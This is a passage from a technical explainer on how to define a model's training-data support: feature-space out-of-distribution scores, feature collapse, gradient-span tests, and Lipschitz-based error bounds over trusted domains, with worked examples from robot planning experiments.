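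Suppose a vehicle's inputs are its speed and the distance to the car ahead, and an engineer switches the distance from metres to millimetres. The hull and a level set with the same coverage still contain the same situations, because the density falls by a factor of 1,000 everywhere. A ball of radius 1, however, now covers distances within one millimetre of its centre instead of one metre. If the engineer records the logarithm of the distance instead, the hull and the level set generally change as well, and only the literal support and the ratio of densities still classify every situation as before. The balls are the most sensitive to the choice of units, but the Lipschitz constant of the error also depends on it, so engineers who use that constant to bound the error have to choose fixed units anyway.

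## Support as closeness in a learned feature space

Before an image classifier outputs a label, it computes a list of internal activations, or features, from the image. Engineers can also use these features as coordinates for measuring the distance between inputs. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of an input x, usually taken from the last layer before the output. Then x counts as inside the training support when φ(x) is close to the feature vectors of training examples.

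The argument for this definition is that the pixel distance between images is a poor measure of their similarity. Suppose a small photograph shows black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel swaps the black and white pixels. The two images show the same thing, but they are about 55 apart, the largest distance possible between images with 3,072 values from 0 to 1. Training pushes a classifier to give images with the same label similar features, so a good classifier should place the two close together. It should also ignore many other changes irrelevant to its task, such as a different background.

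### Two scores for closeness

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and which of them vary together. The score of an input is

M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

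This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures deviations relative to the usual spread along each direction, so a small deviation adds a lot to the distance if the training features vary little in that direction. The full method also shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class and combines the scores from several layers.

The score treats the features of each class as Gaussian. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance worked about as well as the network's own output layer, or better, and cites this as evidence for the assumption. This is weak evidence that the assumption suits a membership test, because classification depends on which class average is nearest, while a membership test depends on how the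 density of features falls off far from all the averages.

Sun and colleagues make no such assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They rescale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

z(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

r_k(x) = the k-th smallest of the distances ‖z(x) − z(x₁)‖, …, ‖z(x) − z(x_N)‖

An input is inside if r_k(x) is at most some threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes computing the same distance for every training example and setting the threshold to the value that a fraction α of them exceed. Because the network has fitted the training examples, their features may lie closer together than those of new inputs, so the test may reject more than a fraction α of new inputs. Setting the threshold on held-out data avoids this.

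A small example with two features shows how the scores differ. Suppose cats have an average feature vector of (10, 2) and trucks of (2, 10). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of each class has a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99 from its average. For the nearest-neighbour score, take k = 2 and three training cats at (8, 2), (10, 2) and (12, 2). The threshold is the largest distance from any of these cats to its second-nearest neighbour, which is 0.080 after rescaling the vectors to unit length.

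| New feature vector | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 2) | 4 (inside) | 0.055 (inside) |
| (10, 4) | 16 (outside) | 0.183 (outside) |
| (20, 4) | 41 (outside) | 0.032 (inside) |

In ordinary distance, (14, 2) is twice as far from the average cat as (10, 4), but it differs from the average in the direction in which cats vary most. The scores differ for (20, 4), which points in the same direction as the average cat but is twice as long. Rescaling removes this difference in length, so the nearest-neighbour test cannot detect it.

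### Feature collapse

Both scores depend on an input only through its features. If the network gives two very different inputs the same features, which researchers call feature collapse, no test on those features can distinguish the inputs.

Suppose a network predicts a vehicle's braking distance from its speed and the amount of ice on the road, but every training example comes from a dry road. The network may learn features that depend on speed alone. An icy-road input then has the same features as a dry-road input at the same speed, so its distance to the training data in feature space can be zero even though the prediction is dangerously wrong.

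Nothing limits how far away such inputs can be. Take the simplest case, a linear feature map φ(x) = Wx that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features. There are at least 2,560 independent directions v with Wv = 0. For any training example xᵢ and any number t,

φ(xᵢ + t·v) = Wxᵢ + t·Wv = φ(xᵢ)

The input xᵢ + t·v passes every test that xᵢ passes, but its distance to every training example grows without limit as t grows. Even a region of radius zero in feature space therefore contains inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values have a limited range, which caps the distance but does not remove the problem.

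Collapse is harmless if the true function ignores whatever the features leave out. In that case the error h also depends on the input only through φ(x). If h has Lipschitz constant L_φ with respect to distances between features, then for any training example xᵢ

‖h(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(xᵢ)‖ + L_φ · ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

This would be an excellent basis for a guarantee because it could cover the shifted stripes and every change of background. But the training data cannot confirm that the condition holds. In the braking example, the true distance depends only on speed for every input in the training sample.

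### Bounding the distortion from both sides

One remedy is to train the network so that its features roughly preserve distances between inputs. For two positive constants L₁ and L₂ and all inputs a and b, this means

L₁ ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖a − b‖

The upper bound prevents a tiny change to an input from moving its features far. The lower bound prevents collapse, so if φ(x) is within r of φ(xᵢ), then x is within r/L₁ of xᵢ. If the error h has Lipschitz constant L in the input space, its norm at x is at most ‖h(xᵢ)‖ + L·r/L₁.

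Two methods from 2020 use this idea. DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, scores an input by its distance to learned class centres. During training, it penalises the network if the scores respond too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. SNGP, by Liu and colleagues, uses a network of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction u(x) to its input x. SNGP limits the size of the weights so that u has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Each block then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, and m blocks together multiply it by a factor between (1 − c)^m and (1 + c)^m.

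These bounds loosen quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the factor lies between about 0.001 and 58, so two inputs whose features are r apart could be about 1,000r apart. The lower bound also cannot hold everywhere if the network has fewer features than input values. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 512 gives the same features to some pair of opposite points on every sphere. At best, the bound can hold on a smaller set, such as a low-dimensional surface that contains the data.

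Smith and colleagues argued in 2021 that the convolutional networks used in practice do not meet the conditions under which SNGP's kind of weight limit guarantees a two-sided bound. They noted that the methods still detect outliers well, and suggested that the limits preserve the coarse, blurred content of images. Postels and colleagues also found in 2022 that such methods detect outliers well, but that their uncertainty estimates become unreliable as the data gradually shift.

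A strict lower bound also weakens an advantage of using features, which is that images of the same thing can be close together. The shifted stripes show the same thing but are 55 apart in pixels, so their features must be at least 55·L₁ apart. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences the network may ignore.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature collapse is a natural result of training a classifier. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other, but those features may not separate the known classes from other inputs. A large feature distance shows that an input has unusual features, but not that it comes from another distribution.

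Their clearest example is a network trained on only three classes of CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly, a task that does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The researchers then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

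Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the score. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ordinary images and outliers, whereas a real detector has no outliers to train on. They tested it on new images, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of outliers: ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside the training set), close-up textures, and nature photographs from iNaturalist. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better, but the figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of the failure comes from the features.

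A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any given kind of outlier and only add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the features of ordinary images and outliers together, and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle that better scoring could close. But the improvement depends on knowing the outliers in advance. In one network, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

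Larger networks reduced both kinds of error but did not eliminate them. ViT-G/14, the largest network in the study, was trained on internet-scale data and still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the oracle at every network size.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model of the data's density would do better. The Mahalanobis score is such a model, with one Gaussian per class in feature space. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fitted ordinary images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. Among normalising flows trained on photographs of celebrities, a better fit did not reliably mean better detection of CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, did fairly well on nature photographs but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct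 noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

Their one-dimensional example shows why a better density model can be a worse detector. Ordinary data come from a Gaussian with mean 0, and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the ordinary data has an AUROC of about 0.855, because it also rejects very negative values, which are almost never outliers. A model with its mean far below zero fits the data badly but ranks larger values as more likely to be outliers, which raises the AUROC to about 0.921, the best possible. But if the outliers were around −2, the same model would do far worse than guessing. A membership test has to work when the location of the outliers is unknown, so this example is a stronger argument against judging density models by AUROC on one set of outliers than against the models themselves.

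Showing the network some outliers during training has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outliers. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by over 10%.

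### The case for feature distances

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that three-class networks are an artificial test and that broad training supplies many of the missing features. Li and colleagues' own benchmark supports this. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and counted the outliers it also accepted. The table gives the results for a detector that uses the network's largest raw class score, which the output layer computes from the features.

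| Network | ImageNet-OOD accepted | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on internet-scale data | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Across 54 networks, they found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were usually better at detecting outliers too. But some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the outliers. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those outliers come from.

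*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* adopts the nearest-neighbour score because of its strong results against competing methods on many datasets. Such a detector can be a useful warning system even if it misses some outliers, but a guarantee restricted to the support would wrongly extend to the outliers it misses. With ViT-G/14 and the threshold above, the guarantee of small error would cover nearly half of ImageNet-OOD, where every label the network can give is wrong.

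### When a detector can succeed

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examine whether any detector can work when trained only on ordinary inputs. They consider a collection of possible pairs, each with a distribution of ordinary inputs and a distribution of outliers. Detection is learnable for the collection if a single algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error on every pair, and the same amount of data is enough for all of them.

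Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose that both ordinary inputs and outliers can occur at a point x, with densities p_in(x) and p_out(x), and that a share π of all inputs are outliers. To minimise errors, a detector should accept x if

(1 − π) · p_in(x) > π · p_out(x)

The training sample contains information about p_in but none about π or p_out, so two situations can produce identical training data and still require opposite decisions.

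Requiring the two supports to be disjoint does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all disjoint pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. Digital photographs meet this condition, but with 256 levels per pixel value, there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR's size, so a result about what happens with enough data is little help in practice.

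*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that disjoint supports for the inlier and outlier distributions do not make detection learnable, even if the detector is unrestricted and the amount of data may depend on the pair of distributions. The obstacle is therefore not the limited flexibility of networks. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs, some of which place outliers in the gaps between the training points. If half of all inputs are outliers, every method has an expected error rate of at least 25% on some pair.

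Detection becomes possible when every outlier is known to lie more than a distance τ from the support of the ordinary data, because a ball of radius τ around a training example then contains no outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that accepting only inputs inside these balls works, and that a fixed amount of data is enough if the size of the support has a known limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier work, that the nearest-neighbour detector also succeeds under such a gap if the space of possible inputs is closed and bounded and the known classes are themselves learnable. They describe it as an open question whether and when outliers that closely resemble the ordinary data can be detected.

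Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and common benchmarks often have a gap of this kind, including in the features of a suitably trained network. But a gap between inputs does not ensure a gap between their features. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart in pixels, and the three-class network still mapped them to overlapping features. Engineers who rely on the theorem in feature space need a value of τ for the features, which they cannot get from ordinary training data.

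### Directions that training has reached

A recent alternative replaces the activations with gradients. The gradient of a network's output at an input x, written ∇f(x, θ), lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each of the network's weights θ. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a formula that Domingos derived in 2020. It compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients at time t during training:

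K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ_t) · ∇f(x′, θ_t)

If the network learns by very small steps of gradient descent from time 0 to time T, its final output is

f(x, θ_T) = f(x, θ₀) − (1/N) · Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xₙ) · eₙ(t) dt

Here eₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on training example n with respect to the network's output, so it is zero once the network fits that example. The formula follows from the chain rule. Each example changes the weights along its gradient, and this changes the output at x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradient at x is at right angles to every training gradient throughout training, the output at x stays at its random starting value. An input could therefore count as inside the support if its gradient lies in the space that the training gradients span. Guo and colleagues predict that extrapolation fails in directions the training data never reached, though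 they do not use the word "support" for this.

They illustrate this with a network of six neurons that learns the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron outputs zero until x exceeds its threshold bᵢ:

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, x − b₁) + … + a₆ · max(0, x − b₆)

When all the thresholds start at 1, every neuron is active for some training inputs, and the test error falls steadily. When the sixth threshold starts at 2, that neuron is never active during training, so a₆ and b₆ never change. At x = 3 the neuron switches on and adds a₆, still at its initial value, to the output, and the test error stays higher. The gradients of the training and test inputs together span more dimensions than those of the training inputs alone, so comparing the two ranks reveals the problem without the correct answers for the test inputs.

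The gradient test can also detect some cases of feature collapse. In the braking example, the weight on the ice measurement has a gradient of zero on every dry road. On an icy road its gradient is generally not zero, even if the weight is zero and the features are the same as on a dry road.

Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the training methods used in practice, where it holds approximately and for the output averaged over the randomness of training. They also prove that, once training has settled and as the step size shrinks, the remaining error lies almost entirely in directions that gradient descent cannot correct. The theorem assumes a smooth network, which excludes the six-neuron example. Because it concerns the average error over the training distribution, it does not bound the error at any single input.

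In their experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits had relatively high accuracy on printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, but low accuracy on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for printed digits whose gradients were more similar to those of the training digits. The gradients of letters had little similarity to those of any digit. These comparisons used only ten images per class, so they illustrate the idea more than they measure a detector's performance.

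An exact version of the test is impractical for large networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. With ten outputs per image, 50,000 training images give at most 500,000 gradients, which span less than 5% of the dimensions of the weight space. The gradient of almost any new image will lie at least slightly outside that span, so engineers would again have to choose a tolerance.

Passing the test does not imply a small error either. Suppose the true function follows the line y = 2x + 1 up to x = 2 and is constant after that. The six-neuron network with all its thresholds at 1 would have the same training data and gradients as before, so x = 100 would still pass the test, even though a network that continues the line would be off by 196 there.

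## Support as balls around the training points

The definitions so far describe where the training data lie, and bounding the model's error requires a separate argument. Control engineers instead start from a bound on the error near a training example and accept the inputs where that bound is small enough. These inputs form a union of balls around the training points. Statisticians also use unions of balls to estimate supports, but without bounding the model's error.

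### The error bound

Knuth and colleagues derive the bound in three short steps. As before, h = f − g is the difference between the true function and the model. Let x be a new input and xᵢ a training example. Subtracting and adding the error at xᵢ changes nothing:

h(x) = (h(x) − h(xᵢ)) + h(xᵢ)

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖h(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ + ‖h(xᵢ)‖

If h has Lipschitz constant L in a region that contains both points, the first term is at most L times the distance between them:

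‖h(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x − xᵢ‖ + ‖h(xᵢ)‖

Developers can calculate everything on the right except L. The last term is the model's error on a training example, for which they have the correct output.

The error can change much more slowly than the true function. If the true function is f(x) = 10x and the learned function is g(x) = 9.9x, the true function has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the error is 0.1x and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1.

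The inequality holds for every training example, so developers can use whichever one gives the smallest value:

‖h(x)‖ ≤ minᵢ (L ‖x − xᵢ‖ + ‖h(xᵢ)‖)

A more distant training point can give a tighter bound than the nearest one. If L is 0.2, a training point 0.1 away with an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.07, while one 0.2 away with an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.05.

### The trusted domain

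The region in which Knuth and colleagues rely on this bound is their trusted domain D, the union of balls of radius r around selected training points:

D = B(x₁, r) ∪ B(x₂, r) ∪ …

They leave out training points where the model's error is unusually large, more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. To get one bound for all of D, they replace the distance with the dispersion b, which is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point. They also replace the individual training error with the largest one in D, called e here:

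ε = L · b + e

Their one-dimensional example uses a straight-line model on the interval from −1 to 2. The dispersion is 0.3633, the largest training error is 0.1161 and L is 0.1919, so

ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.070 + 0.116 ≈ 0.186

The model's prediction is therefore within about 0.186 of the truth everywhere on the interval. Most of this bound comes from the training error. Filling the gaps between the training points could lower the bound by at most 0.070, and lowering it further would require a better model. Outside the interval, L may be larger and the bound may fail.

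An input is inside the support if its nearest selected training point is within r. If r is small enough, the support leaves out gaps that the convex hull includes, such as the one between town and motorway speeds.

A larger radius accepts more inputs but can increase both b and L. The choice of radius depends on the task as well as the data. Knuth and colleagues increase r until it exceeds ε, because their planner needs r > ε to keep the robot inside D, and they give up if L reaches 1. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, the follow-up with the location-dependent bound, starts from the smallest radius at which the balls form one connected piece, because the robot could not plan a route between separate pieces.

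### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

L is the largest slope of the error between any two inputs a and b in D, where the slope is

s = ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

A finite sample contains only some of these pairs, so its largest slope is at most L and may be lower. A guarantee requires a value at least as large as L, so the sample's largest slope can't be relied on to provide one.

Knuth and colleagues try to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the maximum of a random quantity from samples. They draw a batch of random pairs from D, record the largest slope, and repeat this for many batches. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima settle into a stable distribution as the batches grow, it belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, γ:

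P(S ≤ s) = exp(−((γ − s)/α)^β) for s < γ

The estimate of L is the value of γ found by fitting this curve to the recorded maxima. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the maxima are compatible with the curve. The last step adds a safety margin proportional to the standard error of the fit. The margin is 1.96 standard errors if the chosen probability that the result is at least L is 0.975.

This probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. For finite batches, the curve is an approximation, and the theorem does not bound its error. Passing the goodness-of-fit test means only that the test found no clear mismatch between the recorded maxima and the curve.

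The procedure can miss a small region where the error changes steeply. Suppose the inputs fill a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the slope of the error is at most 0.2 except in one ball of radius 0.1. In that ball, the error rises by 0.5 towards the centre, so L is about 5. The ball takes up about five millionths of the cube, and 100,000 random points have about a 60% chance of missing it. If they do, every recorded slope is at most 0.2 and the fit may look excellent.

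Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes a similar objection to CLEVER, a robustness score for neural networks that also estimates a Lipschitz constant from random samples. Goodfellow argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a staircase of 255 levels, with very narrow ramps between the steps, almost every sampled point lies on a flat step. CLEVER then rates the network as highly robust even if small input changes can alter its output sharply.

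More recent work has not removed the problem. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that data from only part of the input space cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the steepest slope may be elsewhere. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it converges to the true value as the sample grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point and a good estimate needs a suitable pair of samples close to it.

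Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, notes that few estimators of the Lipschitz constant L have a proof of convergence. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, offer a provably convergent estimator that runs faster than earlier ones. But an estimate that converges to L can still be too low for every finite sample. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still suggests extreme value estimation for obtaining the constant, which it calls critical prior knowledge for its method.

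If the estimate is too low, ε is no longer a bound. Suppose the true constant in the one-dimensional example were 0.4 instead of 0.1919. The error could then reach 0.1161 + 0.4 × 0.3633 ≈ 0.26, but the procedure would not detect the mistake. It would still calculate 0.186 and accept the same inputs.

Engineers can avoid sampling if they know Lipschitz constants for f and g separately, because the constant of f − g is at most their sum. They may be able to derive one for f from physical laws, and several algorithms compute one for a neural network from its weights. However, the sum can be far too large when the model follows the truth closely. For f(x) = 10x and g(x) = 9.9x, it is 19.9, about 200 times the true value of 0.1. Using separate constants for different parts of D could tighten the bound where the error is nearly flat. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) presents a method that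 estimates such local constants for neural networks, but it also relies on samples.

### Tests on a drone and a robot arm

Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation with a probability of 0.975 for each of the three constants, which gives about 0.93 for the whole guarantee. The baseline planner used neither the trusted domain nor the error bound.

The quadrotor drone had six state variables and six controls, so the model had 12 inputs. The researchers trained it on nine million examples and used another million to estimate L. The estimate was 0.216 including the safety margin, and ε was 0.134. Over 100 random pairs of start and goal, the drone never strayed more than about 0.01 from its planned path. With the baseline, the largest deviation in a run averaged 10.6, and the worst was 153. The comparison favored the baseline, because the researchers planned with two models for it,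 one of them trained on all ten million examples, and counted the smaller error. In a separate test with obstacles, the drone completed 500 runs without a collision.

The data for the robot arm came from an expert's movements and random variations around them. With 2,475 training examples and 275 more for estimating L, ε was 0.111. The largest deviation in 25 runs was 0.038, compared with 1.265 for the baseline. In a second test, which used a model trained on 15,266 examples, the arm had to move from below a table to above it. It made 20 runs without a collision, and its largest deviation was 0.107, under the bound of 0.111.

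The bound held in every reported run, with a wide margin for the drone and a narrow one for the arm. But the runs visited only a small part of D, and 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The results support the method but don't confirm that L is valid throughout the domain.

The 2021 follow-up contains a more informative comparison. It tests a simulated car, a quadrotor and a rope that the robot pulls by one end. These systems have fewer controls than states, which the original method could not handle. The rope has 22 state variables and two controls. The table shows the number of runs in which the system strayed further from its plan than the limit the planner had calculated.

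| Error bound used in planning | Plan stays in D | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training points times L, plus training error | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to training points times L, plus training error | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0 (no plan in 19) | no plan in any run | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
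| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The top two rows use the same formula and the same estimate of L, but the limit always held inside the trusted domain and usually failed when plans could leave it. A formula that grows with distance therefore still needs a trusted domain, because L is valid only where the researchers estimated it. The rope results also show that staying near the data is not enough if the bound ignores the distance to the training points.

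### Noise and temporary departures

The original method assumes that the same input always gives the same output. With noise, two nearly identical inputs can have noticeably different outputs, and the slope between them grows without limit as the distance shrinks. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) applied the earlier estimator to a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a real wheeled robot. In all three cases, the fitted distribution had no upper limit, so the estimated constant was infinite.

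Their replacement is a second network w that predicts the largest likely error at each input. They use extreme value theory to estimate φ, the most by which the true error exceeds this prediction anywhere in D, and obtain a bound for each component of the output:

error at x ≤ w(x) + φ

This bound no longer depends on the distance to a training point. The balls, or in one case a simple box, only mark where the statistical estimate applies. The method assumes bounded noise, and its guarantee depends on five constants, each estimated with 99% confidence, which gives about 95% confidence overall. The wheeled robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. When the planner checked only the intended path for obstacles and not the margin around it, the robot hit a barrel in 40% of runs.

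Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, let a robot leave the region near its data for a while. They bound the error with a weighted form of conformal prediction, in which each recorded error counts less the farther it is from the new input:

weight of example i = ρ^‖x − xᵢ‖, with ρ between 0 and 1

Here ρ is a tuning parameter. If the total weight of the recorded errors is too small, the bound becomes infinite, and the method in effect abstains. The paper's experiments allow a 0.67% chance of error per step, which requires a total weight of at least 149.

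The guarantee assumes that the probability distribution of the errors changes gradually with distance. The limit on how fast it changes is like a Lipschitz constant, but for the distribution instead of the error itself, and it is also unknown. In a simulated test, a car had to cross a gap between two areas with training data. It succeeded in all ten runs, while a planner without error bounds failed in two. A simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the same baseline. In another test with the car, the bounds were least reliable when they mattered most, just after it left the training data. Its prediction errors exceeded the bounds at first and came back within them only as the car collected new data.

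### The price in data

Covering a large region with small balls takes many training points. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V · r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. To cover a cube with sides of length 1, the balls need a total volume of at least 1, so

N ≥ 1 / (V · r^d)

| Dimension | Points needed for r = 0.1 | Points needed for r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 32 | at least 4 |
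| 6 | about 2 × 10⁵ | about 270 |
| 12 | about 7 × 10¹¹ | about 1.4 million |
| 20 | about 4 × 10²¹ | about 10¹² |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the balls neither overlap nor extend beyond the cube, which is impossible. Randomly placed points also leave gaps that take still more data to fill. Covering all possible images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 would take more than 10¹³⁰⁰ balls, even if each had a radius of 5.

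The quadrotor experiment worked with 12 inputs mainly because L was small, which kept the error bound small even though the training points were far apart. By the same volume argument, nine million balls can cover the box from which the researchers drew the training data only if their radius is at least 0.32. That is large for a box in which most inputs range from −1 to 1 and the three angles only from −0.16 to 0.16.

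Reducing L is often much easier than collecting more data. Halving L halves L · b without any new points, while halving the dispersion b takes about 2^d times as many points, or 4,096 times as many in 12 dimensions. The 2021 follow-up therefore trains its models to avoid steep changes in the error as well as large errors. Stronger smoothness assumptions can also reduce the amount of data needed.

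If developers can choose which inputs to test, they need fewer tests where the error is clearly small. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function and certify it to within an accuracy η. Applied to the size of the error, ‖h(x)‖, with maximum E, their result is that the number is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (E − ‖h(x)‖ + η)^d

In six dimensions with η = 0.1, parts of the region where the error is close to its maximum contribute 10⁶ per unit of volume, while parts where the error is 0.5 below the maximum contribute about 21. The reduction is large if the error is high in only a few places, but the dimension remains in the exponent and the method still needs a valid Lipschitz constant.

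The number of balls can also enter a guarantee through its failure probability. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, bound the error of a network that helps choose the settings of a safety controller. They cover the operating region with M balls and bound the chance that the error exceeds ε anywhere by

2 · M · K · exp(−(ε − L · r)² / (2σ²))

Here K is the number of candidate settings and σ measures how much the error at a fixed input varies between training runs. M grows exponentially with dimension, but a moderate increase in ε offsets this growth because ε appears in the exponent. Multiplying the number of balls by a million requires increasing (ε − L · r)² by only about 28σ². But the method assumes that large errors are rare at every input, including inputs far from any training example. That assumption fails if every training run produces the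 same large error at an input that the data do not cover.

### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

Far fewer balls are needed if the inputs lie on a surface with a low intrinsic dimension m. Covering a surface of m-dimensional volume v with balls of radius r takes at least roughly v / (V_m · r^m) balls, where V_m is the volume of the m-dimensional ball of radius 1. For a flat sheet of area 1 and balls of radius 0.1, this lower bound is 32, whether the surrounding space has three dimensions or 3,072.

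The robot arm's model had 14 inputs, seven joint angles and seven controls. Covering a 14-dimensional unit cube with balls of radius 0.1 would take at least 10¹⁴ points, but 2,475 examples were enough for a useful trusted domain D, because the expert's movements followed a few curves and D consisted of the space around them. The guarantee therefore covered only movements similar to the expert's.

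The balls still extend in every direction, so L has to be valid in directions off the surface as well as along it. Data that lie exactly on a curve contain no information about how the error changes when the robot moves away from it. For the arm, the random variations around the expert's movements supplied this information.

Noise also limits how close a training point can be to a new input. If every value in a small colour photograph has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two photographs of exactly the same scene are typically about 0.78 apart. The distance term in the error bound then stays near 0.78L, and adding any realistic number of photographs would not remove it.

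### When all training points are about equally far away

In many dimensions, the nearest training point may be hardly closer than the farthest. Beyer and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, give a condition under which this happens. Let Δ be the distance from a new input to a random training point. If

Var(Δ) / (average of Δ)² → 0 as d grows

then, for a fixed number of training points, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest tends to 1.

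Independent coordinates satisfy this condition. The squared distance between two draws from a standard Gaussian is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 2 and variance 8. The distance therefore averages about √(2d), but its standard deviation stays close to 1 as d grows. The table gives approximate distances from a typical new input to 50,000 training points.

| Dimension | Nearest training point | Farthest training point |
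|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 3,072 | 75 | 82 |

In 3,072 dimensions, balls of radius 70 would reject practically every new input, while with a radius of 85, a new input would fall inside the balls around nearly all the training points. The error bound from the nearest training point is also almost no better than the bound from a random one, because the distance term is 75L instead of about 78L. Ten times as much data would barely change this.

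Structure in the data can keep distances from becoming nearly equal. If two underlying numbers determine all 3,072 coordinates through a linear formula, distances vary as much as they do in a plane. Separate clusters also make distances vary, because a new input from one cluster is much closer to its own cluster than to the others. Within a cluster, however, distances may still be nearly equal if the points vary independently in many directions.

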